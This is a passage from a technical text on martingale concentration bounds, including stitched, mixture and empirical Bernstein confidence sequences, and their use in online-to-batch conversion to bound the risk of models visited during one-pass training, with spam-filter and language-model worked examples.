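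$$S_n \le 2\sqrt{\tilde V_n\,\varepsilon_n} + \frac b2\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n = \log\frac1\delta + 2\log\left(1 + \log_2\frac{\tilde V_n}{b^2}\right).$$

The shares add up to $\pi^2\delta/6$, about $1.64\,\delta$, so $\delta$ has to be set slightly below the failure probability one wants. The extra term from not knowing the variance is now a logarithm of a logarithm, which grows very slowly.

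Within each band, this argument uses a constant threshold for $S_n$, and that wastes something. The supermartingale in Freedman's proof gives more. For $b = 1$ and any fixed $\lambda > 0$, Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S_n < \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\varphi(\lambda)}{\lambda}\,V_n \quad\text{for all } n,$$

where $\varphi(\lambda) = e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda$ as before. No variance level appears. The threshold is a straight line in $V_n$, which is valid everywhere but tight only near one value of $V_n$, and the choice of $\lambda$ decides which.

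Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, use one such line per band and join the lines into a single curve. They call this stitching. They choose each line so that its ratio to $\sqrt{V_n}$ is the same at both ends of its band. If each band ends at twice the variance where it starts, the main term is at most $1.436\sqrt{V_n L}$, where $L$ is the logarithmic factor. The corresponding bound is $2\sqrt{V_n L}$ with a constant threshold in each band, and $1.414\sqrt{V_n L}$ when the variance is known in advance. In the spam example, with $V_n = 100$ and a total failure probability of 0.01, the constant thresholds limit $S_n$ to 65, the stitched lines limit it to 46, and Freedman's inequality with $v = 100$ fixed beforehand limits it to 32.

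Time-uniform bounds like these hold at every step simultaneously. Freedman's inequality is also time-uniform, but with a single $v$ it gives the same threshold after ten steps as after ten thousand, whereas a stitched bound tightens as the run goes on. An engineer can check the stitched bound after each batch and stop training as soon as it is small enough. Stopping this way would invalidate a bound proved for a single $n$ chosen in advance.

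The double logarithm is unavoidable. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of $n$ independent terms with mean 0 and variance 1 comes arbitrarily close to $\sqrt{2n\log\log n}$ infinitely often, so a threshold that holds forever must grow at least that fast. In practice, a bound that holds forever is only moderately wider than one for a fixed time. Howard and colleagues compute such a bound for sums with Gaussian-like tails, and it stays within twice the width of an ordinary fixed-time interval while the number of observations grows by five orders of magnitude.

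Another way to combine many values of $\lambda$ is to average the supermartingales themselves. An average of nonnegative supermartingales that start at 1 is again a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies once and there is no union bound. This is the method of mixtures. When both $S_n$ and $-S_n$ have Gaussian-like tails, averaging over a normal distribution of $\lambda$ gives

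$$|S_n| < \sqrt{(V_n + \rho)\log\frac{V_n+\rho}{\delta^2\rho}} \quad\text{for all } n,$$

where $\rho$ sets the variance at which the bound is tightest. It grows like $\sqrt{V_n\log V_n}$, which is eventually worse than the stitched bound. But Howard and colleagues find that it is the tighter of the two over about three orders of magnitude, and few experiments last longer than that. A poor choice of $\rho$ does little harm. With $\delta = 0.05$ the threshold is about 3.0 standard deviations at the variance for which one tuned it, and 3.6 at a hundred times that variance.

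### From variance to forecast errors

An empirical Bernstein inequality replaces the unknown variance in a Bernstein-type bound with an estimate from the data. For independent data, the usual proof bounds the mean in terms of the true variance, bounds the true variance in terms of the sample variance, and combines the two with a union bound. Finzi and colleagues note that the best-known version of this proof, by Maurer and Pontil in 2009, does not extend to martingales. A different, shorter argument works for martingales.

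Before each step, let someone forecast the coming pre-update loss $\hat\ell_t$. The forecast $Y_t$ may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on the new batch. Losses and forecasts lie between 0 and $\Delta$. Write $A_t = Y_t - \hat\ell_t$ for the forecast minus the loss, which one can compute as soon as the loss arrives. The aim is to bound

$$B = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n D_t = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(R(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t\big),$$

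the amount by which the training log understates the average risk.

The proof rests on the function $v(x) = x - \log(1+x)$, defined for $x > -1$. (Here $v$ is a function, not the variance level of Freedman's inequality.) It is never negative and is close to $x^2/2$ for small $x$. Its useful property is that

$$e^{x - v(x)} = 1 + x$$

exactly. Subtracting $v(x)$ in the exponent turns an exponential into a straight line, and to find the expected value of a straight line one only needs the mean of $x$.

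Now take any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\Delta$, and let $q_t = \lambda(R(w_{t-1}) - Y_t)$, the forecast's error about the risk, scaled by $\lambda$. Since $\lambda D_t = q_t + \lambda A_t$,

$$e^{\lambda D_t - v(\lambda A_t)} = e^{q_t}\,e^{\lambda A_t - v(\lambda A_t)} = e^{q_t}(1 + \lambda A_t).$$

The past determines $q_t$, and given the past, $\lambda A_t$ has mean $-q_t$. The whole expression therefore has conditional mean $e^{q_t}(1 - q_t)$, which is at most 1 because $1 - q \le e^{-q}$ for every $q$. This step holds however bad the forecast is.

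It follows that

$$U_n = \exp\Big(\lambda S_n - \sum_{t=1}^n v(\lambda A_t)\Big)$$

is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality it stays below $1/\delta$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ gives, for all $n$,

$$\lambda B < C + \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n v(\lambda A_t), \qquad C = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the training log, because a function of the observed losses replaces the conditional variance in Freedman's proof.

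### The free parameter and the grid

A simpler formula follows from the inequality $v(x) \le x^2/(1+x)$, which is another way of writing $\log(1+x) \ge x/(1+x)$. Let $\hat V$ be the average of the squared deviations $(\hat\ell_t - Y_t)^2$. Since $\lambda A_t$ is never below $-\lambda\Delta$,

$$B \le \frac C\lambda + \frac{\lambda \hat V}{1-\lambda\Delta}.$$

To minimise the right-hand side, write $1/\lambda = \Delta + y$. It becomes $\Delta C + Cy + \hat V/y$, which is smallest at $y = \sqrt{\hat V/C}$, and the result is

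$$B \le \Delta C + 2\sqrt{\hat V C}.$$

As in Freedman's proof, one must choose $\lambda$ before the run, but the best choice depends on $\hat V$. One can instead fix a finite grid $K$ of candidate values before the run, apply the bound to each, and take a union bound over the grid. This allows one to pick the value that gives the smallest bound after the run, but replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(|K|/\delta)$. The method is a form of peeling, since each $\lambda$ is best for one level of variance. If neighbouring grid values differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the main term grows by about 1.5%, in addition to the increase from the larger logarithm.

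To state the closed formula for every possible $\hat V$, Finzi and colleagues use a finer grid. It is spaced like floating-point numbers, with each power of two subdivided into equal steps, and smaller values of $\lambda$ get smaller shares of $\delta$. Their formula holds with

$$C \le \frac1n\left(\log\frac1\delta + 4\log\log\frac n\delta + 6\right).$$

This allowance is larger than necessary. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bracket is about 21, compared with 4.6 for $\log(1/\delta)$ alone. A grid of 14 values for $\lambda\Delta$, namely $2^{-1/2}, 2^{-1}, \dots, 2^{-7}$, gives 7.2 instead.

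Suppose that the spam filter misclassifies 100 of its 10,000 emails and that every forecast is 0.01. The closed formula limits $B$ to 0.0113. The original form, which keeps the sum of $v(\lambda A_t)$, gives 0.0044 with the 14-value grid, close to the 0.0032 that Freedman's inequality gives when the variance is known in advance. Part of the improvement comes from the grid, which adds less to the bound, and the rest from not using $v(x) \le x^2/(1+x)$, which overstates $v$ by a factor of 2 near zero. Finzi and colleagues report that the original form makes the variance term about five times smaller for their data.

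The linear term $\Delta C$ is three times as large as its counterpart in the convenient form of Freedman's inequality, and no better proof could remove it. Consider a loss that equals $\Delta$ with probability $p = \log(1/\delta)/n$ and is 0 otherwise. With probability close to $\delta$, all $n$ observed losses are 0. If the forecasts are also near 0, then so is the estimated variance, but the true risk is $p\Delta = \Delta C$. Knowing the true variance would have revealed the rare large loss, but a bound based on observed losses has to allow for one that has not yet occurred.

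### What a poor forecast costs

Given the past, the expected squared deviation of a loss from its forecast is the conditional variance plus the square of the forecast's error about the risk:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat\ell_t - Y_t)^2 \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}\big] = \sigma_t^2 + \big(R(w_{t-1}) - Y_t\big)^2.$$

A poor forecast makes the variance term larger, but the bound still holds. The table shows how much larger the term becomes for the filter with 100 errors in 10,000 emails, using the original form, the 14-value grid and $\delta = 0.01$.

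| Forecast of each loss | Sum of squared deviations | Bound on $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, the true error rate | 99 | 0.0044 |
| Average of the losses so far | about 99.5 | 0.0044 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 0.0053 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.0189 |

Always forecasting 0.5 uses no information about the variance, so the bound is slightly worse than Freedman's inequality with the safe choice $v = 2{,}500$. A forecast of 0.1, ten times the true error rate, loosens the bound by only about a fifth. Forecasting with the average of past losses loosens it by almost nothing. That average starts from a guess of 0.5 before the first email, but its error shrinks so quickly that it adds only about 0.5 to the sum over the whole run.

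But a model improves during training, so an average over all past losses lags behind. Suppose the error rate is 30% for the first 1,000 emails and 1% from then on. The conditional variances add up to about 299. Forecasting with the average of all past losses adds about 78, because the early errors keep the forecast too high for thousands of steps. Using the average of the last 100 losses adds only about 7. Any forecasting rule is allowed as long as it uses nothing from the current batch, and Howard and colleagues suggest using trends, seasonal patterns or a separate machine learning model. For language models, Finzi and colleagues use the expected loss under the model's own probabilities for the next token.

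One could instead estimate the variance directly and use an upper bound on it in Freedman's inequality. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, prove tight upper bounds by applying the forecasting argument a second time, to the squared deviations. But they assume that the conditional mean and variance stay constant, which is not true of a model's losses during training.

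### Which inequality came first

Theorem 4 of the confidence-sequence paper by Howard and colleagues is a martingale concentration inequality with a variance term that one can evaluate on the original data. It covers dependent observations with changing conditional means, and it uses the sum of squared deviations from any predictable forecasts. Finzi and colleagues later described their own theorem as, to the best of their knowledge, the first such inequality, but even the journal version of the earlier paper, which Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas cite for Theorem 4, dates from 2021, four years before theirs.

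The two proofs use the same function. For $\Delta = 1$, Howard and colleagues start from an inequality that they credit to Fan, Grama and Liu's 2015 paper. In the notation used here, it is

$$e^{\lambda a - v(-\lambda)a^2} \le 1 + \lambda a \qquad\text{for } a \ge -1 \text{ and } 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

They then bring in the forecast, take the conditional expectation, and finish with $1 - q \le e^{-q}$ and Ville's inequality, as above. Finzi and colleagues replace the earlier inequality with the identity $e^{\lambda a - v(\lambda a)} = 1 + \lambda a$. The ratio $v(x)/x^2$ falls as $x$ rises, so $v(\lambda a)$ is never larger than $v(-\lambda)a^2$. For the same $\lambda$ and forecasts, the later bound is therefore at least as tight.

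The size of the improvement depends on $\lambda$. In the spam example the difference is less than half a percent. But for $\lambda = 0.5$ and a loss that falls short of its forecast by the full range, so that $a = 1$, the later correction term is 0.095 and the earlier one is 0.193. The best $\lambda$ is large when $C$ is large compared with the variance, which is typical after a union bound over many models, so the later paper's improvement matters in this case. The later paper also adds the simple formula $\Delta C + 2\sqrt{\hat V C}$ and the extension to whole classes of language models.

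The earlier version has an advantage of its own. It depends on the data only through the sum of squared deviations, so stitching and mixtures apply to it directly. Let $Q_n$ be that sum, or 1 if the sum is smaller, with the average of past losses as the forecast. For losses between 0 and 1, Howard and colleagues obtain

$$|B| < \frac{1.7\sqrt{Q_n(\log\log(2Q_n) + 3.8)} + 3.4\log\log(2Q_n) + 13}{n}$$

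for all $n$ at once, with probability at least 0.95. For the spam filter this gives 0.0058 after 10,000 emails. It is about three times the half-width of an ordinary 95% interval for a single $n$ chosen in advance, and the constant 13 accounts for over a fifth of it.

### The closed forms of 2025

A formula that anyone can type into a spreadsheet is convenient, and Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, looked for a tighter one. Their starting point is again the inequality from the 2015 paper, but they exchange the roles of its two variables. The deviation $A_t$ takes the place of $\lambda$, and the free parameter takes the place of $a$. The free parameter then enters the exponent only through itself and its square, as it would for Gaussian data, which makes the method of mixtures much easier to apply. With their recommended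 settings, and leaving out a correction that soon becomes negligible, the result for losses between 0 and 1 is

$$|B| \le \frac2n\sqrt{U_n\left(\log\frac1{4\delta} + \frac12\log(2U_n)\right)}, \qquad U_n = 8 + \sum_{t=1}^n v(-|A_t|).$$

The new mixture bound holds simultaneously for all $n$ after a short starting period, which the paper reports is usually under 100 observations. The paper also gives a stitched version with the double logarithm, but the formula of Howard and colleagues remains tighter in the limit. In the paper's experiments, that advantage appears only beyond about a million observations, and the new mixture bound is narrower below that.

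Their comparison includes a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that avoids a grid by choosing a new $\lambda$ at every step from past data. It controls a weighted average of the losses, with the successive values of $\lambda$ as weights. If the mean is constant, the weights do not matter. When Chugg and Ramdas let the mean drop from 0.8 to 0.2 partway through a simulation, this bound failed to follow the unweighted average, while their own bound and that of Howard and colleagues did. For a training run, the guarantee would apply to a weighted average of the visited models' risks.

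Exchanging the roles makes the bound looser for accurate models. The function $v(-|A_t|)$ grows without limit as $|A_t|$ approaches 1, and $|A_t|$ is close to 1 when a filter that rarely errs makes a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, each mistake adds about 3.6 to $U_n$, while half its squared deviation is 0.49. After 10,000 emails, the 95% bound is about 0.0085, compared with 0.0058 from the formula of Howard and colleagues. At an error rate of 50%, the new formula gives the tighter bound, 0.0211 compared with 0.0227. The new formula is therefore better early in training, and the older one is better once mistakes have become rare.

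## Bounding the average risk of the models visited in one pass

Every one-pass run records the model's loss on each example before updating on it. Online-to-batch conversion uses these losses to bound the population risk of the models the run produced. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, used Azuma's inequality to show that this works for any online algorithm, meaning any procedure that updates its model as the examples arrive. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, used Freedman's inequality instead, which gives much faster rates when the losses are small.

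### The conversion and its premises

As in the spam example, $D_t = R(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t$ is a martingale difference as long as the past determines $w_{t-1}$ and batch $t$ is a fresh draw given the past. The conversion also requires losses between 0 and $\Delta$, which gives the increment bound $b = \Delta$. If the accumulated conditional variance cannot exceed $v$, solving Freedman's inequality for $x$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

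$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T R(w_{t-1}) \;<\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat\ell_t + \frac1T\left(\frac{bL}{3} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{bL}{3}\Big)^2 + 2vL}\,\right), \qquad L = \log\frac1\delta .$$

The formula does not involve the number of parameters or a covering net. For comparison, a union bound over all parameter settings allows a generalisation gap of about 82 nats (units of log loss with the natural logarithm) for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, trained on 100 million documents with losses between 0 and 11.

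The formula doesn't guarantee that the logged losses will be low. That requires a bound on the regret, which is the sum of the pre-update losses minus the smallest sum that any single fixed model would have achieved on the same data. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) states the combined result in general terms, showing that an algorithm with low regret on arbitrary sequences also has low excess risk on independent draws from one distribution. Regret bounds often depend on the size of the model class, so using one can reintroduce the parameter count.

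The formula also needs a value for $v$. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile get one from the risk itself. A loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so its conditional variance is at most $R(w_{t-1})$, and $V_T$ is at most $T$ times the average risk $\mu$. The unknown $\mu$ then appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it gives

$$\mu < M + 2\sqrt{\frac{Ma}{T}} + \frac{36a}{T}, \qquad a = \log\frac{TM+3}{\delta},$$

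where $M$ is the average pre-update loss. If the total loss $TM$ stays bounded as the run gets longer, the error shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

The constant 36 makes this formula loose on short runs. For the spam filter with 100 errors in 10,000 emails and $\delta = 0.01$, it puts the average risk within 0.039 of the observed error rate. The bound that uses only the range of the losses gives 0.015, and the forecasting bound gave 0.0044. At an error rate of 1%, the formula becomes tighter than the range-only bound after about 300,000 emails.

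### A language-model run in numbers

Suppose a language model trains for 100,000 steps, and its batch loss always lies between 0 and 11 nats. Guessing uniformly among 60,000 possible tokens costs 11 nats. Suppose also that the conditional standard deviation of the batch loss is 0.05 nats at every step, so $v = 250$ for the whole run and 2.5 for the last 1,000 steps. With $\delta = 0.01$, the average risk exceeds the average pre-update loss by at most the following amounts:

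| Bound, in nats | All 100,000 steps | Last 1,000 steps, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Freedman, one batch per step | 0.0007 | 0.034 |
| Freedman, one document per step | 0.0005 | 0.0048 |

The average over the whole run is very precise but not very interesting, because it includes the nearly random models from the start. The window covers the models people care about, but its error, in the second row, is fifty times larger. Nearly all of that error comes from the increment bound. With $b$ close to 0, the error would be 0.0048. Sharper forms of Freedman's inequality help only partly. The convenient two-term form gives 0.022, and Bennett's form gives 0.015.

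No proof could give a much tighter bound from these assumptions alone. A batch loss that falls 11 nats below the risk once in 48,400 steps on average, and otherwise hardly moves, has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. A single drop lowers the average over the 1,000-step window by 0.011 nats. The chance of at least one drop in the window is about 2%, twice the permitted failure probability, so any valid bound must allow for it.

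A real batch cannot behave like that if it is an average over many independent documents. The same model $w_{t-1}$ processes all the documents in a batch before the update, so we can add them to the martingale one at a time. With 1,024 documents, each has a weight of 1/1,024, and the increment bound falls from 11 to 0.011 while the accumulated variance stays the same. This gives the last row of the table, and the only added assumption is that documents within a batch are independent.

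If the standard deviation is unknown, the forecasting bound gives 0.0012 for the whole run, with accurate forecasts, the 14-value grid and one batch per step. That is nearly twice the error with known variance, but far below the range-only figure.

Developers report averages over windows like this one. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B, an open language model, on 608 billion tokens and averaged the training loss over the last 10 billion. That is about 2,400 steps with batches of 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens. The average loss was 2.6057 nats for a run that kept this batch size throughout and 2.5891 for a run that doubled it twice.

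If the standard deviation is again 0.05 for a batch of 1,024 independent documents, the document-by-document bound gives an error of about 0.0033 for each run, with a combined failure probability of 1%. The difference of 0.0166 nats is larger than the two errors added together, so the second run's models had a lower average risk over the window. With one batch per step, the error for the constant-batch run alone would be 0.017. Merrill and colleagues then trained both models on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. The difference shrank to 0.0053, which is less than the two errors added together.

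### Choosing the window afterwards

The figures for the window apply only if someone chose it before seeing the losses. Suppose the risk has levelled off, and an engineer splits the run into 100 windows of 1,000 steps and reports the one with the lowest average loss. Each average has a standard deviation of 0.0016 nats, so the lowest of the 100 will typically be about 0.004 nats below the true risk by chance.

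A union bound allows this freedom but makes the bound looser. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile use one in the proof of their main theorem to bound the average risk over every window that ends at the last step. There are $T$ such windows, so each gets a share of the failure probability proportional to $1/T$. In the example, $\log(1/\delta) = 4.6$ becomes $\log(T/\delta) = 16.1$. The error for the last 1,000 steps rises from 0.0048 to 0.0090 with one document per step, and from 0.034 to 0.12 with one batch per step. Writing down a short list of candidate windows beforehand gives a smaller increase. With ten windows and one document per step, the error rises from 0.0048 to 0.0059.

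The additional looseness in the bound comes from choosing where the window starts. For a fixed start, Freedman's inequality already covers every later end point, as long as the variance accumulated since the start stays below $v$.

### When the premises fail

The requirement that the past determine the model leaves engineers a lot of freedom. They may change the learning rate after looking at the log, or return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss jumps. But the batches that caused the jump have to stay in the average. If the log omits them, the remaining losses have been selected partly for being low, so their average understates the risk.

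Freshness is harder to guarantee. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) treats language-model pretraining as a setting where every batch consists of unseen tokens, unlike training on the CIFAR image collections, where the run starts to revisit examples after 0.5% of its length. Repeated passes violate the freshness assumption, and a nominal single pass can also violate it.

Near-duplicates do so in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose 2% of the documents are copies of earlier ones, and the model's loss on copies is 1.5 nats lower than on new text. The average logged loss is then 0.03 nats below the risk on new text, over forty times the 0.0007 in the table, and a longer run doesn't reduce this gap. The gap is an error if the collection process introduced the copies. If popular passages recur just as often in the population of future text, the repeats are legitimate draws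 and the guarantee holds.

Freedman's inequality still gives a bound when the data are ordered or drifting. Let $R_t(w)$ be the expected loss of $w$ on the distribution that batch $t$ comes from, given the past. Then $R_t(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t$ has conditional mean zero by definition, whatever the order of the data, so the inequality bounds the average of $R_t(w_{t-1})$. The logged losses therefore show how well each model did on the kind of data that came next. If a spam filter trains on all the advertisements first and the phishing emails afterwards, none of its early models is tested on a phishing email, so a low average loss in the first half doesn't show how they would do on one.

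To state the bound for a single target distribution, we must also bound the difference between $R_t$ and $R$. If the probability of every event differs by at most $d$ between the two distributions, the risks differ by at most $\Delta d$. With $\Delta = 11$, even $d = 0.001$ allows a difference of 0.011 nats, sixteen times the statistical error for the whole run.

Curation on its own is a problem only when the target differs from the curated distribution. In the OLMo experiment, the growing-batch run finished with a lower training loss than the constant-batch run and also did better on C4, a collection of web text. On the Pile, another text collection, the constant-batch run did better, with a loss of 2.1471 nats against 2.1521.

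If the developer knows the sampling probabilities, weighting the losses can undo the effect of curation. *Online Variance Reduction for Stochastic Optimization* (Borsos, Krause and Levy, 2018) studies training that draws some examples more often than others. Dividing each loss by the ratio of the example's sampling probability to its probability under uniform sampling restores the right expected value, even if the sampling probabilities change during the run in response to earlier losses. However, weighting can increase the variance. If forum posts make up half of the target population but only 5% of the sample, their losses get a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0.53. Even if every document had a loss of 3 nats, the weighted losses would be either 30 or 1.6, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Weighting also cannot recover documents that a filter removed entirely.

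The last premise, bounded loss, fails for an unmodified language model because the log loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the actual token approaches zero. Clipping the recorded loss at 11 nats makes the proof valid, but the guarantee then applies to the clipped risk. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. This removes the need for $b$, but the assumption is hard to check, whereas clipping can enforce a bound.

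### From the average to one model

People usually want to deploy one model. If the loss is convex in the parameters, they can average the parameter vectors. The risk of the averaged model is then at most the average of the risks, so the same bound applies to it.

Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, but log loss is convex in the predicted probability, so one can average predictions instead. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) does this for density estimation, where its final predictor is the average of all the densities the online procedure visited. The same argument applies to an ensemble of all the networks in a run or a window, although running thousands of networks for each prediction is rarely practical.

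Another option is to pick one of the visited models at random. Its expected risk over the draw equals the average risk, but a particular draw may have higher risk. If the visited models are on average 0.05 nats worse than the best possible model, Markov's inequality guarantees only that a random one has at most a 10% chance of being at least 0.5 nats worse.

Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile choose the model deterministically. They test each one on all the examples that arrive after it, add a penalty that grows as fewer test examples remain, and return the model with the lowest total. A union bound over the models makes the choice safe, and the risk of the chosen model is at most

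$$M + O\left(\frac{\log^2 T}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{M\log T}{T}}\right)$$

with high probability. For 100,000 steps, however, this means about five billion evaluations on a batch, compared with 100,000 in the training run itself. Comparing a few saved checkpoints on held-out data is far cheaper.

None of this bounds the risk of the final model in a non-convex run. Suppose that all the visited models have a risk of 2.6 nats except the last, which has a risk of 11. The last model raises the average over 100,000 models by only 0.00008 nats, far too little for any bound on the average to rule out. The model produced by the last update hasn't been tested at all, because no batch follows it. Guarantees for the last iterate exist, but they use properties of the loss and the algorithm that the conversion does not use.

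One such property is stability. Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh (2025), in *OEUVRE*, estimate the risk of the current model by testing each new example $z_t$ on two successive models:

$$\hat R_t = \ell(w_{t-1}, z_t) + (1-\gamma_t)\big[\hat R_{t-1} - \ell(w_{t-2}, z_t)\big].$$

Neither model has trained on $z_t$, so the difference between the two losses estimates how much the latest update changed the risk. The formula uses this difference to correct the old estimate. The weight $\gamma_t$ controls how quickly old evidence loses influence. After rescaling, the estimation error is a martingale, and Pardeshi and colleagues bound it with an Azuma-type inequality.

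The width of their bound depends on a limit on how much one update can change the loss on any example. If this limit shrinks like $1/T$ over $T$ steps, the width shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$. For online gradient descent with the usual step sizes, the limit shrinks only like $1/\sqrt T$ and the width like $T^{-1/4}$, which is still 0.056 at 100,000 steps, ignoring constants. Nobody has a usable limit for neural networks, so they substituted a rough proxy based on the size of the update. On two handwritten-digit datasets, the estimator followed the test loss more closely than four tuned alternatives. It did less well on data that changed abruptly, a case the theory does not cover.

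### A faster rate for strongly convex losses

Convexity allows averaging, and strong convexity also makes the error shrink faster. A loss is $\nu$-strongly convex if it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as a quadratic with curvature $\nu$. Kakade and Tewari, in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms*, use strong convexity to bound the excess risk, $R(w_{t-1}) - R(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the model with the lowest risk.

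Their main idea is to apply Freedman's inequality to a different martingale. The pre-update loss is noisy even for an excellent model, because some batches are simply hard. But a hard batch raises the loss of $w^*$ too, so much of the noise cancels in the difference between the two losses. Write $e_t$ for the excess risk of $w_{t-1}$, and let

$$\xi_t = e_t - \big(\hat\ell_t(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t(w^*)\big),$$

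where $\hat\ell_t(w)$ is the loss of $w$ on batch $t$. This is a martingale difference, and its variance falls as training approaches $w^*$. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the two losses differ by at most $G\|w_{t-1} - w^*\|$. Strong convexity implies that a model far from $w^*$ must have a high excess risk, namely $\|w_{t-1} - w^*\|^2 \le 4e_t/\nu$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\xi_t^2 \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}\big] \le G^2\|w_{t-1} - w^*\|^2 \le \frac{4G^2}{\nu}\,e_t .$$

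Now let $E$ be the sum of the $e_t$ and $\mathrm{Reg}$ the regret. The best fixed model in hindsight does at least as well on the data as $w^*$, so $E \le \mathrm{Reg} + \sum_t \xi_t$. A peeled version of Freedman's inequality bounds the last sum by about $2\sqrt{V_TL}$ when the variance term dominates, and $V_T$ is at most $4G^2E/\nu$. This gives

$$E \le \mathrm{Reg} + 4G\sqrt{\frac{EL}{\nu}} .$$

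The right-hand side grows only like the square root of $E$, so $E$ cannot be much larger than the regret. Solving the inequality, and allowing for the increment bound, Kakade and Tewari obtain

$$\frac ET \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{T} + \frac{4G}{T}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\mathrm{Reg}}{\nu}} + \max\left\{\frac{16G^2}{\nu},\, 6\Delta\right\}\frac LT$$

with probability at least $1 - 4\delta\ln T$. Some online algorithms have a regret of at most $G^2(1+\ln T)/(2\nu)$ on such losses, and for these the excess risk falls like $(\ln T)/T$. By convexity, the same bound holds for the averaged parameters. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile get a fast rate only when the total loss is small, whereas here the best model may have a substantial loss, as long as the regret is small.

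Because of its constants, the fast-rate bound is again tighter than the range-only bound only in long runs. With $G = \Delta = 1$, $\nu = 0.1$ and a total failure probability of 0.01, the fast-rate bound on the excess risk after 100,000 steps is 0.017, of which the regret contributes only 0.0006. Applying a range-only inequality to the same $\xi_t$ gives 0.010. The fast-rate bound becomes the smaller of the two at about 300,000 steps, and after a million steps it is 0.0018, compared with 0.0031 for the range-only bound.

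Kakade and Tewari also apply their theorem to PEGASOS, an algorithm for training support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. PEGASOS draws random subsets of a fixed training set, so the "population" here is the training set. The result shows that the algorithm comes close to the best achievable value of the training objective, but it does not cover performance on new data.

The factor $\ln T$ comes partly from averaging over early models. If the excess risk at step $t$ is proportional to $1/t$, its average over the run is of order $(\ln T)/T$, while the last model's excess risk is of order $1/T$. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) finds the same pattern for language models. Its bound for the average over sample sizes is of order $(k\log n)/(2n)$, where $k$ is the effective number of parameters, and its estimate for a model trained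 on all $n$ samples is $k/(2n)$. The estimate comes from subtracting one upper bound from another, which the paper acknowledges is not a valid derivation. In logistic regression, the extra logarithm is a known defect of the conversion. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) has the extra logarithm in its bound and cites a proof by Mourtada and Gaïffas that the best methods avoid it.

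Unequal weights can reduce the influence of the early models. *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (Yan, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) defines the conversion to output a weighted average. If model $t$ gets a weight proportional to $t$, an excess risk proportional to $1/t$ averages to a constant times $1/T$, without a logarithmic factor. Freedman's inequality still applies because weights fixed in advance leave the conditional means at zero. With constant variance, the weighting increases the main error term by only about 15%.

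### Recent uses

In several papers from 2025 and 2026, the regret bound is the main part of the argument, and Freedman's inequality extends it to new data. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that answers questions with many correct answers. After each attempt, the learner sees one correct answer but never finds out whether its own was correct. The learner therefore cannot observe its losses before each update, so there is no log of losses to convert into a risk bound.

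Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem with a bound on the number of mistakes that holds for every sequence of questions. The learner keeps a weight for each possible rule about which answers are correct. It gives the answer with the most weight, drops every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer, and doubles the weight of the remaining rules that reject its own answer. The total weight never increases, while the weight of the true rule doubles with each mistake, so with $N$ rules the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. The conversion turns this into an error rate of order $(\log N + \log(1/\delta))/m$ after $m$ examples. If each rule has 1,000 parameters of 32 bits, the bound allows up to 32,000 mistakes, so guaranteeing an error rate of 1% takes millions of examples. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses Freedman's inequality in the same way for related problems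 with other kinds of feedback.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) applies the conversion to many martingales at once. A multicalibrated predictor's forecasts are right on average within each of many groups, so that among the patients in any group who receive a forecast of 30%, about 30% fall ill. The proof uses a separate martingale for each pair of group and forecast level, and it needs peeling because each martingale's variance is random. Each martingale changes only when its forecast level is used, so rare levels accumulate little variance and Freedman's inequality gives them tighter bounds than Azuma's would. The proof takes a union bound over groups and levels instead of models. With 1,000 groups and 100 levels, this adds about 12 to $\log(1/\delta)$, however large the predictor is.

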